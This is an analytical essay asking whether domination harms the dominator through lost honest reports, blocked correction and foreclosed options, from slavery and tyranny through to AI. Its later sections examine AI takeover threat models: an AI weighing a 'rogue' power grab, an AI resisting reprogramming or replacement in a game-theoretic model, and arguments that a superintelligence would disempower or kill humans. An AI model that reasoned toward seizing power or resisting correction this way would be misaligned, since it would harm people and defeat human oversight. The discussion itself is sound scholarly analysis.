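# Does domination carry its own costs? Lost information, blocked correction and closed options

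## What the argument claims and what would make a cost binding

Domination, in political philosophy, is unchecked power over someone else. Much of the writing on it concerns the people subject to it, but some thinkers hold that a ruler, an owner or a machine that brings another intelligence under its control also harms itself, because it stops hearing honest reports, silences those who would have caught its mistakes, and closes off possibilities it cannot reopen. Others reply that a capable enough ruler can avoid these losses, withstand them or leave someone else to bear them. The familiar examples are kings, dictators and slaveholders. The question now extends to AI, because companies own AI systems and retrain them at their discretion, and because a sufficiently capable system might one day hold the same kind of power over people.

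Frederick Douglass, who grew up enslaved in Maryland, recorded an example in his *Narrative* of 1845, part of which the Modern History Sourcebook reprints. Colonel Lloyd, the planter on whose land Douglass lived as a child, reputedly owned a thousand slaves, too many to know by sight. While out riding one day, he met a Black man and asked whom he belonged to. The man, who did not recognize him, said he belonged to Colonel Lloyd. When pressed, he added that the colonel treated him badly and worked him too hard, but gave him enough to eat, such as it was. The colonel rode on. Two or three weeks later, the man's overseer told him he was being sold to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. He was taken away at once in chains and never saw his family again.

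Douglass gives the story as hearsay ("It is reported of him"), so its details may have been exaggerated in retelling, but he saw the effect of such stories firsthand. He writes that slaves who were asked about their masters "almost universally" said they were contented and their masters were kind. Slaveholders sent spies among the slaves to learn what they really felt, which taught the slaves to keep quiet. Douglass could not remember ever denying that his own master was kind. He did not consider this quite lying, because he judged his master's kindness against that of other slaveholders nearby.

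The man on the road told Lloyd the truth because he did not recognise him as his owner. Lloyd's response made another honest report less likely, but it is much less clear whether that hurt him. He did not let the two men who kept his horses answer him, and he often whipped them when they least deserved it, so he can't have learned much from them about why a horse was slow. But he also tarred his garden fence and treated tar on a slave's body as proof of theft, which gave him evidence without having to ask anyone. He was also rich enough that Douglass compares his wealth to Job's.

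### Pettit's test

The most discussed test for domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), he held that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and without fear of penalty. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same definition to artificial intelligence. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says an agent interferes when it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, say), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these.

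Domination is the power to interfere with another agent at will and without effective check, whether or not anyone uses that power. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer lets the worker say anything at election time, the worker still speaks by permission. The person, group, state or AI system that holds this power is the dominant agent, and whoever is subject to it is the subordinate.

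Power can change what people say even when it is not used, because speakers consider what might happen to them. Suppose an honest complaint would bring a worker an expected benefit *b*, but with probability *p* the boss takes offence and inflicts a harm *h*. The worker gains by speaking only if *b* is greater than *p* × *h*. A mild boss may keep *p* low, but when *h* is the loss of a livelihood or, for an enslaved person, sale to a Georgia trader, a low *p* is enough to keep them silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) describes a worker who does whatever his boss says because the boss, though he has never threatened him, has fired others in front of him. Even honest praise loses its value to the listener, because if the contented and the discontented both say they are content, the master learns nothing by asking.

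A promise not to punish people does little to make them candid, because the person with the power to punish can take the promise back. Pettit holds that only external checks reduce domination, and the same point applies to candour.

Pettit allows that someone can be dominated without knowing it, but whether subordinates distort what they say depends on what they believe. The man on the road was entirely in Lloyd's power, yet he spoke freely because he thought he was talking to a stranger. People who wrongly believed they were in someone's power would be silenced just as much. The loss of information therefore depends on perceived power, and a dominant agent who can listen without being noticed may avoid part of it.

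Influence differs from domination. A friend who persuades someone by giving reasons leaves that person's options unchanged, and would meet Pettit's test only if he could deceive at will and nobody could stop him. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that a gifted talker who could talk gullible people out of their savings would count as dominating them even if he never tried to.

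Authority that people can contest also falls outside the definition. A state constantly interferes with its citizens, but on Pettit's account it need not dominate them if elections, courts and free speech give them an equal share in controlling that interference. Their control must be good enough that a citizen who has a prison built near his home has reason to blame bad luck rather than ill will. Such an authority gives critics some protection from the people they criticise, so it is the natural comparison when assessing the costs of domination.

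Extermination is different again because it leaves nobody to command or lie to. It removes the danger posed by another intelligence, but also any honest reports that intelligence could give, and no choice is harder to reverse. A good argument against destroying another intelligence may therefore not count against ruling it, since a ruler keeps its labour and at least some of the knowledge that a destroyer loses.

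Whether domination is wrong is a separate question from whether it benefits the dominator, since a master who lost nothing by dominating his slaves would wrong them just as much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists mostly agree that domination is unjust but disagree about whether its definition should include that judgement. Pettit's definition does not, because he calls power "arbitrary" when nobody checks it, whether it is used well or badly.

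### People, companies and machines

Slavery and tyranny are the standard cases of people dominating people. People's power over AI systems has much the same legal form as ownership of any other property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems belong to the companies that create them, and that the leaders of those companies are legally entitled to decide what happens to them. They can reprogram a system or switch it off. Calling this domination extends Pettit's idea, because he treats domination as an evil only where natural persons suffer it, and whether present systems have wills to override is an open question. The question about costs doesn't depend on the answer, since a developer who rewards agreeable replies may get them even from a system with no inner life.

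In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers government by a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Rost argues that, by Pettit's test, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest what it did. No such governor exists, and Pettit is firm that a power someone might acquire later is only possible domination. But less capable systems already manage people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut paid hours and dismiss workers, usually with no means of appeal. Pettit's school would probably say that the company dominates the workers through the software.

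### Three losses that overlap

The dominant agent supposedly first loses independent signals, meaning reports whose errors do not depend on the errors or wishes of the recipient. Subordinates may lie, but even their honest reports can be distorted by their position. Douglass thought that many slaves sincerely believed their own masters were better than other people's, sometimes when the reverse was true.

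Information is also useless to a ruler if nobody can press it on him, which is the problem of blocked correction. Factual correction shows an agent that it is wrong about the world or about how to reach its goal. Goal correction changes or overrules what the agent is trying to achieve. By its own standards, an agent clearly has reason to want factual correction, but it may see goal correction as defeat. Dominant agents sometimes deliberately refuse both. Douglass says that Austin Gore, one of Lloyd's overseers, followed a general maxim among slaveholders that it is better to whip a dozen slaves than to let them see an overseer proved wrong. Gore gave up factual correction to keep his authority.

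The remaining loss is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A ruler who scatters a people or erases a mind may later discover a use for it and be unable to restore it. For Salib and Goldstein, the option at stake is trade. Destroying the other party rules out all later bargains with it, and they argue that many small bargains would be worth far more in the long run than victory.

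The losses from missing information, blocked correction and closed options should not simply be added up, because one act of suppression often produces all three and the value of each depends on the others. Suppose a ruler has a plan that is equally likely to yield 10 or nothing, and a fallback that yields 4 for certain. An adviser can find out in advance how the plan will go. If the ruler listens and the fallback is still available, he gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. If the adviser doesn't have this knowledge or can't speak, the ruler does best to gamble on the plan, which yields 5 on average. If only the fallback is missing, he also averages 5. Each loss alone therefore lowers his average by 2, and the three add up to 6. But a ruler who suffers all three together still averages 5, so he has lost only 2.

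The error can also run the other way. If a ruler has two honest advisers and needs only one, he loses nothing by dismissing either but loses 2 by dismissing both. If he assesses each dismissal as though the other adviser would stay, he will think he can dismiss both without loss. Rost argues that something similar happens among institutions. Accountability, contestation and the power to shut an authority down can work as separate checks while governors and governed have roughly comparable ability. Under a vastly more capable governor, they begin to fail together because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. The argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, but it gives a reason to expect the losses to occur together.

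### When domination pays and when a cost binds

Measured by the dominant agent's own goals, domination pays when

*G* + *D* > *L*

where *G* is the gain from control, *D* is the danger that control removes, and *L* is the joint loss of information, correction and options. All three are differences from the best alternative, such as trade or contestable authority.

*D* is easy to forget. When an enslaved man named Demby fled a whipping and stood in a creek refusing to come out, Gore shot him dead. As Douglass remembered it, Gore defended himself to Lloyd by saying that if one man refused correction and lived, the others would copy him, and the slaves would end up free. Lloyd accepted this and kept Gore in his post because he judged that danger worse than the loss of a worker.

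In Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic model, humans and human-level AIs with conflicting goals fight mainly because each is a danger to the other. An owner would rather have a system whose goals overlap with his own by eighty percent than by forty, so he has reason to reprogram or replace the second. The system expects this and so has reason to resist. Each side does best to disempower or destroy the other whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Both can foresee that conflict would harm them badly, but this doesn't deter either of them. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that continued trade is worth more than winning. This depends on each side having something the other wants, which they expect to remain true for longer than many people suppose.

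In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith describes an AI comparing its best "rogue" option, meaning an attempt to gain power that its makers did not intend, with its best non-rogue option. The appeal of the rogue option depends on how much the AI values the power, how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. If takeover is very easy, fear of failure no longer deters the AI, and its scruples about particular methods matter less because it has many methods to choose from. The choice then depends mainly on whether the AI prefers having taken over to its best alternative.

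The losses of information, correction and options still count under that simplification because they come after a takeover succeeds and make it less valuable. They therefore matter even to an AI that has little to fear from resistance. But as Carlsmith notes, such an AI needs to see only some advantage in having taken over to prefer takeover. To change its choice, the losses would have to cancel that whole advantage, and a superintelligence might lose little if it could learn what people know by other means.

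A cost can therefore be real but fall mostly on someone other than the dominant agent. The man Lloyd sold bore most of the cost of his own honesty. Even a cost that falls on the dominant agent, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, may change nothing. A cost is binding if it is large enough to make the dominant agent refrain when it foresees the cost, or to end its dominance when it does not.

Deterrence requires the agent to expect *L* to exceed *G* + *D*. This requirement partly undermines the argument, because a ruler whom everyone flatters will struggle to find out what he loses from the flattery. Removal can happen even if the agent doesn't foresee the losses, but they must reach whatever keeps it in power, such as its soldiers, its revenue or its ability to detect a plot, and usually a rival or a revolt must take advantage of them. Ronald Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma concerns this kind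 of loss. He claims that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows of their discontent and the less secure he is.

Whether domination benefits a ruler is a separate question from whether it lasts. A king might do worse than he would have under a constitution, never learn this, and rule until he dies. His losses would exceed his gains without changing his conduct or removing him from power. Another king might benefit from domination for thirty years, then fall within a week to a conspiracy that nobody had dared to report. He might still think the thirty years were worth it. The argument therefore needs evidence both that dominant agents blunder and that their blunders changed their conduct or lost them their position.

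## The case that domination defeats itself

People have argued for a long time that domination ruins the dominator, but hardly anyone makes the whole case in one place. The strongest version combines the work of several writers, most of whom had something narrower in mind, such as marriage, central planning or the running of large organisations. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent cannot rule well without knowledge that lies scattered across many other minds. This comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.
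2. People hide or distort what they know when they speak to someone with power over them. John Stuart Mill argues this about marriage, and the economist Kenneth Boulding about organisations.
3. Every agent makes mistakes, and it has good grounds for trusting its own judgement only if others are free to contradict it. This is Mill again, in *On Liberty*.
4. Power lets an agent ignore contradiction, so its mistakes last longer. The political scientist Karl Deutsch supplies this step.
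5. Free minds will produce valuable things that nobody can specify beforehand, and a ruler who suppresses those minds forfeits them. Mill and Popper both give reasons for thinking so.
6. Ignorance and error eventually threaten the agent's hold on power. Ronald Wintrobe argues this about dictators.

The earlier steps concern how much is lost through domination. Whether that loss constrains a dominator depends on the last step, which has the fewest arguments supporting it.

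### What a ruler cannot find out

Mill published *The Subjection of Women* in 1869, when English law still gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. Men of the time confidently described women's nature, but Mill thought they could not know it. The only woman most men had studied closely was their own wife, and she had reasons not to show herself fully to someone with authority over her. He compared her to a son whose father loves him but does not know sides of his character that all his friends know. Mill thought that people who look up to someone tend, without noticing it, to show him their best side, or the side he most likes to see.

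This goes further than fear of punishment. A boss who wants honest complaints can try to make reprisals rarer or milder. The wife in Mill's example may have nothing to lose except a little of her husband's regard, and he still doesn't learn what she thinks. But the example also counts against the conclusion that domination defeats itself. On Mill's account, men had ruled women in ignorance throughout recorded history without losing their hold. He thought men lost a great deal by it, including the use of half the available talent, but most of them never noticed.

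In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper criticised the planner who wants to remake a whole society at once. He wrote that such a planner can easily centralise power but cannot centralise all the knowledge needed to use it wisely. Popper credited this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and added that the planner, unable to find out what millions of different people want, tries to make them less different through education and propaganda. People under this pressure stop saying what they think, so the planner ends up knowing even less than when he started. Popper concluded that "the greater the gain in power, the greater will be the loss of knowledge".

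He is surely right that nobody can collect everything that everyone knows. But a ruler who only wants to stay in power needs much less than that. He needs to know who is plotting against him and whether the harvest will feed the army.

Boulding extended the worry to organisations in general in a 1966 lecture to American economists. He said that almost all of them give their decision-makers false pictures of the world, and that the larger and more authoritarian the organisation, the likelier its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". He offered no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why size and fear might compound each other. Suppose bad news has to pass through five levels of officials, each of whom passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the top about a third of the time. If fear lowers the probability to 0.5, it reaches the top only about 3 percent of the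 time, even though each official still passes on half of the bad news he hears. The leader could ask people at the bottom directly, but then he faces Mill's problem.

A ruler can be badly informed without being in danger. Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma explains how one can lead to the other. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), he argues that threatened subjects avoid saying or doing anything that might displease the ruler, so a dictator has more to fear as his power grows. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage.

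Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist leader of Romania. In late 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest elsewhere in the country, in front of a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. Tens of thousands had cheered him in the same square in 1968. Video of the 1989 speech shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

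The idea is much older than Wintrobe, who cites Xenophon. In Xenophon's dialogue *Hiero*, a tyrant complains that praise gives him no pleasure because he suspects it is flattery. Unlike Ceauşescu, Hiero knows that people may be hiding their views from him, and a ruler who knows this can take precautions. The police who frighten people into silence can also break up a revolt, so repression doesn't obviously make a ruler less safe on balance. Gehlbach and colleagues built a formal model to work out when it does.

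### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is mostly about what society loses when it silences people, but part of its argument concerns what the silencer loses. Mill held that to silence an opinion is to assume that one cannot be wrong about it. He considered the objection that governments must act on their best judgement and cannot wait for certainty. He replied that trusting an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from trusting it while forbidding anyone to try. Mill thought people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that experience alone is not enough because it takes discussion to interpret it. Even a ruler who happens to be right gives up his grounds for thinking so when he bans contradiction.

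Mill also observed that absolute princes, who are used to unlimited deference, usually feel completely confident in their opinions on nearly every subject. If so, a ruler who silences his critics will underestimate how many mistakes he makes, so foresight is even less likely to restrain him.

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Deutsch described power, in a narrow sense, as being able to talk instead of listen, and as "the ability to afford not to learn". He meant this partly as a warning. An organisation that takes such power to extremes, he wrote, is like a torpedo, driven entirely by its past. But someone powerful enough not to need to learn can also survive his mistakes. A weak state that misjudges a neighbour may disappear, while a strong one may lose a war on a distant border and carry on much as before.

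Suppose a ruler has reserves worth 100, gains 3 a year from being in control, and loses 5 a year to uncorrected mistakes. His reserves shrink by 2 a year, so they last 50 years, which is longer than most reigns. If he gained 5 a year, they would never run out. Deutsch's line therefore explains both why powerful people stay ignorant and why many of them don't mind.

### What a free mind might turn out to be worth

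The case for keeping options open is harder to make, because nobody can say what the lost options would have been. Mill gives a reason to take the loss seriously anyway. In the chapter on individuality in *On Liberty*, he says that unoriginal minds cannot see the use of originality, and that if they could see what it would do for them, it would not be originality. Popper makes a related point in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, arguing that if human knowledge grows, nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow.

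A ruler who suppresses everyone whose use he cannot see will therefore suppress some future discoverers. Choosing more carefully won't solve this, because the information he would need does not exist yet. *On Liberty* closes with the similar argument that a state that dwarfs its people to make them more docile, even for good purposes, will find that "with small men no great thing can really be accomplished".

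This reasoning has a gap, because if nobody can specify what a free mind will produce, nobody can be sure that the ruler will like it. A free mind might produce a vaccine or a better way to organise a revolt. Mill was mainly concerned with society as a whole, which may well gain from surprises on average. It is less clear that a ruler gains, since a surprise can threaten his own position.

### The argument applied to AI

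Elon Musk has made probably the best-known version of the argument as applied to machines. In July 2023, in a talk about his new AI company, xAI, he said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that the other planets and all the moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than people.

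He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a fuller version in February 2026. An AI that wants to understand the universe, Musk said, needs intelligence to survive, spread, and increase in both amount and variety. He argued that eliminating humanity would add only a minuscule number of robots, all identical, while the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might have developed. Musk described this as a matter of probabilities, and he did not expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are.

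The argument has some force against extermination, because it weighs a tiny gain against the loss of something unique. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI wanting variety could make its AIs different from each other. The argument has much less force against domination. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, Musk compared future humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch from a distance and don't try to rule. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he hoped that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. By Pettit's test, people dominate those chimpanzees, because they could close the reserve and no chimpanzee could stop them. A curious AI might leave people alone to see what they do undisturbed,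 but it might also experiment on them, as curious people do on animals.

Musk gave a different reason in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). He questioned whether a digital superintelligence would be resilient enough to stay reliable, and suggested that humans could be a safeguard if it proved vulnerable. This reason is closer to the argument about independent signals, since something that disables or corrupts the machines may leave people unaffected. It also gives the AI some reason to leave people free, because a backup that needs the main system's permission to act is no use once that system has gone wrong.

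*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) treats variety as a condition of intelligence and argues that an AI forced to pursue a single goal would become worse at reaching it. An agent cannot examine every possible course of action; even a game of chess allows about 30⁶⁰ sequences of moves. Animals manage because evolution has given them many values, which direct their attention and hold one another in check. For example, fear can take over when an animal approaching something it wants hears a twig crack. Heylighen concludes that having many values keeps an intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world.

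But these values all belong to one agent, and a tyrant can have as many conflicting motives as anyone else. Heylighen comes closer to Popper when he says that no AI system could gather meaningful knowledge of the world on its own, however much computing power it had. He thinks that takes people with intuitions and experience, helped by AI, robots, satellites and microscopes. An AI might be able to operate most of that equipment itself, so his claim depends on how much people contribute that the AI could not. His own conclusion is that today's language models have no drive to dominate anyone, which leaves open what would happen to an AI that did.

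The argument also applies to people who control AI. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that autonomy may be a fundamental property of cognitive systems and that it inherently resists control. Beyond some level of intelligence, people could therefore no longer impose alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human interests and values, and would have to negotiate it. Morris, a science journalist, acknowledges that the framework is speculative. It also defines autonomy so broadly that it includes trees and slime moulds, yet people grow and fell trees without negotiating with them. Even if Morris is right about advanced AI, control would fail because the AI resists it, which could happen even to a perfectly informed controller.

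### A claimed proof

The argument also circulates on internet forums about AI risk, sometimes in posts written largely with chatbots. These posts show that the idea has an audience, but they carry no authority beyond their reasoning. One version is presented as a proof that no rational superintelligence would dominate humanity. It relies on maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

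The supposed proof scores outcomes from 0, for total ruin, to 1. On this argument, an AI that dominates everyone might have a fatal blind spot that only an independent mind would have noticed, so its worst case is 0. If it shares power with free humans, the worst that can happen is that it has to keep sharing, which is worth more than 0. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, therefore favours sharing.

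The rule has done almost no work here, because the result follows from the scores. Free humans might turn hostile and destroy the AI, perhaps with the help of another AI that they build. If the table includes that possibility, the result changes:

| | The AI has a fatal blind spot | Free humans turn hostile and win | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominate | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share power | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

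Now the two options tie. If the blind spot only cripples the AI, leaving it with 0.1, domination wins under maximin. The scores in this table are as arbitrary as those in the supposed proof, and the answer depends on them just as completely. Someone who uses maximin because nobody can list everything that might go wrong also can't rule out partnership going badly wrong.

Austin Gore's defence of killing Demby also rested on a worst case. Maximin doesn't inherently favour sharing power, and a frightened tyrant can use it too. Assigning probabilities makes the question clearer. If one of the two disasters in the table is certain to happen, sharing power has the higher average score only when the blind spot is more than about 62 percent likely. The choice therefore depends on how likely such blind spots are and how much damage they do, and we can't learn either from decision theory alone.

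### What is left

*Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that its author drafted with the AI model Claude, makes a more careful case that domination is "eventually self-defeating". It imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy or malicious, that share a limited supply of computing power and learn from each other's different approaches. One mind gets slightly ahead, uses its lead to acquire more computing power, and gradually crowds out the rest. The others suffer first, but the dominant mind suffers too once it has overused the supply and lost the variety it was learning from.

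The dominant mind can see the collapse coming but carries on, because it can usually shift the damage onto the others or delay it beyond the period it cares about. It can also keep the others from noticing, for instance by persuading them that they too are about to rise. The essay concludes that greater intelligence won't solve the problem and that the others have to impose limits on whichever mind becomes dominant. It offers no data or formal model, and it guarantees the eventual collapse by assuming that the dominant mind can never replace what it took from the others. But its point about delay is sound and fits Deutsch's remark about what power allows.

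The argument supports only a conditional claim. Suppose an agent makes mistakes that it cannot detect by itself, and other minds have knowledge that would reveal them but will share it only if the agent cannot punish them for doing so. Then dominating those minds makes the agent worse at getting what it wants, whatever that is. If the agent can see this, it has reason to give up some of its power, provided that the mistakes will set back its goals more, within the time it cares about, than control will advance them.

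These conditions can hold for one kind of knowledge and fail for another, even under the same ruler. Colonel Lloyd's whippings kept him from learning what his grooms knew about his horses, but he could still use the tar on his fence as evidence.

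## The case that a dominant agent can avoid or afford the costs

Some writers think a sufficiently capable ruler or machine could get around the lack of honest reports, as Lloyd did with his tar, or live with it. They give four independent reasons for this.

A dominant agent might replace the minds it subdues with others that serve it better, or get what it needs from people without leaving them free. It might also lose something real but gain more than it loses, or make someone else bear the loss.

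Domination is worthwhile when the gain from control (*G*) plus the danger it removes (*D*) exceeds the combined loss of information, correction and options (*L*). Substitution and extraction reduce *L*. The affordability argument is that *G* + *D* exceeds *L* even without that reduction. The displacement argument can hold even if the total loss exceeds the total gain, because the dominant agent counts only its own share of the loss.

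Most people who make these arguments about AI are explaining why a superintelligence would kill everyone, not why it would rule them. The arguments carry over from killing to ruling, but not the reverse. If human advice isn't useful enough to justify keeping people alive, it isn't useful enough to justify keeping them free either.

### Substitution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. In the book's online resources, under *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they consider the view that it would want people for their diverse perspectives. They say that even if a superintelligence did benefit from diverse advice, it could get better advice by designing a wide range of AI minds, which could be far more varied than people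 and use much less energy.

Working with a human can make an AI's results worse. In chess, a human and an AI playing together beat a human playing alone but lose to an AI playing alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI does alone.

The medical example is imperfect evidence about human advisers to a superintelligence, because the doctor has the final say. A bad result may only mean that doctors overrule the machine when they shouldn't. A superintelligence would have the final say itself and could ignore its advisers whenever it liked. Their advice would require little beyond their upkeep, and would justify that upkeep if they occasionally noticed something that every AI had missed.

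Suppose a superintelligence has made a serious mistake, and each outside mind it consults has a one in ten chance of spotting it. If the minds' errors are unrelated, the chance that fifty of them all miss it is about half a percent. Now suppose the superintelligence designed those minds, and one time in five the mistake comes from an assumption it built into all of them. In those cases all fifty miss it, and designing more minds with the same assumption can't raise the overall chance of catching the mistake above 80 percent. Fifty people who didn't share the assumption would catch nearly all the rest if each had the same one in ten chance, but they might not be able to follow a vastly more intelligent agent's problem well enough to have that chance.

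Substitution therefore depends on the designer not passing its own blind spots on to the minds it designs. The case for it would be weaker if AI systems kept making the same mistakes as one another on questions where people make different ones. Researchers can measure how often existing models share mistakes, though a superintelligence might be better at designing varied minds than any AI company is today.

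This reply is also in some tension with Soares's own views about danger. He thinks a superintelligence would want to stop humanity from building a second one, because the second could threaten it. But a mind capable enough to find a superintelligence's mistakes, and independent enough to point them out, sounds a lot like the rival he describes. The superintelligence could protect itself by keeping the power to rewrite or delete its advisers, but by Pettit's test it would then dominate them, and they would have the same reason to flatter it that Lloyd's slaves had to praise their master.

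A superintelligence might avoid losing information by building advisers that don't care whether anyone deletes them. No human ruler has ever had that option, so this argument is much stronger for a machine. But the superintelligence would have to be right about what its advisers care about, and it can't find that out just by asking them.

### Extraction

Musk hoped that a maximally curious AI would keep humanity around because people are interesting. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this rarely ends well for the flies.

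Alexander argues that an AI that found people interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness, and could let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. It might also get bored. He says scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Leaving human society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations, perhaps with people as crude as the citizens in the game SimCity. He predicts that the AI would scan everyone, vaporise the originals, run its simulations, and eventually lose interest in those too.

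In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would need curiosity. They point out that chess programs win without any feeling of dedication, and argue that a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without being fascinated by it. If it did want fascinating minds to study, it could probably build some more fascinating than ours, and if it wanted a record of its origins, it could keep a digital file.

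Brain scans and simulations could reduce the loss of independent signals. People hide what they think from someone who can punish them, but a brain scan takes away their chance to hide it. A simulated person who doesn't know that he is in a simulation has no reason to flatter whoever is running it. Stored records of people would also keep some options open. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI keeping records of humanity and one day selling a copy to aliens. They consider this the most plausible story in which any humans go on living after a takeover, though not a happy ending.

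The reply depends on the assumption that an AI can collect what people have to offer once and then keep it. A scan would capture everything people knew that day, but nothing they would have worked out afterwards. A simulation could supply some of that if it were accurate enough, but the AI would need to check it against real people, and under Alexander's prediction it has vaporised them. If it simplified something that turned out to matter, its later simulations would all share the error. It could keep the detailed scans and rerun them, but it would do so only if it came to suspect that the simplified version was wrong.

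Extraction would fail if free people kept producing useful things that their records and simulations did not. It looks most promising for settled facts, such as how human memory works or what people really think of the regime. It looks less promising for criticism, because a scan can be used only to answer questions that someone asks, while a free critic can raise one that nobody had thought of.

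### Knowing what to look for

The best objection to substitution and extraction is that both assume the dominant agent already knows roughly which kinds of diversity or which facts it will need. A designer of varied minds has to decide how they should vary, and someone simulating humanity has to decide which details to leave out. Popper's point that nobody can anticipate future knowledge applies to both decisions.

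Katzenstein (2014), a former student of Karl Deutsch, recalls in *Karl Deutsch* that Deutsch liked to tell a story about a king who hired Johannes Kepler as an astrologer and unknowingly funded the founder of modern astronomy. Deutsch set the story at the Danish court, although Kepler in fact worked in Prague for the Holy Roman Emperor. A court that designed its own ideal astrologer would presumably have got very good astrology but not the new astronomy.

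But Kepler made his discoveries while serving an emperor, so the story doesn't show that a patron must give up power in order to benefit from surprises. An agent can also create variety without knowing what it is for, by varying its designs at random and keeping what works, much as evolution does. Nobody selected human diversity for its usefulness to a superintelligence either. People share one basic brain design, and their differences may not help the machine notice what it misses.

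So this answer shows that substitutes could miss something important, but not that free people would catch it. An uncertain agent might sensibly keep both if it didn't have to give up too much to keep people free. How much it would have to give up is disputed.

### Affordability

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an exchange with an imaginary objector, Soares gives a blunt version of the argument that a dominant agent can bear the costs. When the objector points out that people haven't killed all the cows, Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. (Britain had about 3.25 million horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924.) He says cows survive largely because nobody yet knows how to rearrange the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good meat, the number of cows may fall too. Likewise, he argues, a sufficiently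 capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into "an even better trading partner".

The objector then says that plenty of horses are still around because people like them. Soares agrees, and says an AI would let people live if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed anything else it could make from them. But he thinks nobody knows how to build such an AI.

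A horse's labour was worth something in 1924, but often less than its feed. Human labour could likewise be useful to a dominant agent but worth less than people's upkeep, so the argument that the agent could accept losing it doesn't require people to be useless. This possibility also challenges Salib and Goldstein, who expect continued trade between humans and AIs to be worth more than victory. Their view draws support from David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything.

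Yudkowsky gives an example of trade in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Both work less if Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, with Freedonia working 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

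Trade has saved Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could instead seize the land that feeds Sylvania's workers and use it to feed the same number of its own, it would gain about 45 hours of labour, from people who work faster than the Sylvanians did. Ricardo's law doesn't rule this out, because it compares trading with leaving each other alone. A contributor to *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem doesn't rule out one party doing better still by killing the other and taking its things.

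Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objects strongly to the idea that colonists traded little with Native Americans. The objection is correct, but it weakens the argument that trade protects the weaker party, since the colonists traded with Native Americans and still took their land.

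Trade protects a weaker party when something else already prevents theft. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of an AI that wants cat videos and a person who can make a hundred of them a day. If the world were going to last only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's resources even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success, because it could make so many more videos with those resources. Comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade only once there are guarantees against seizure. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights as guarantees, but somebody would have to be able to enforce them against the stronger side.

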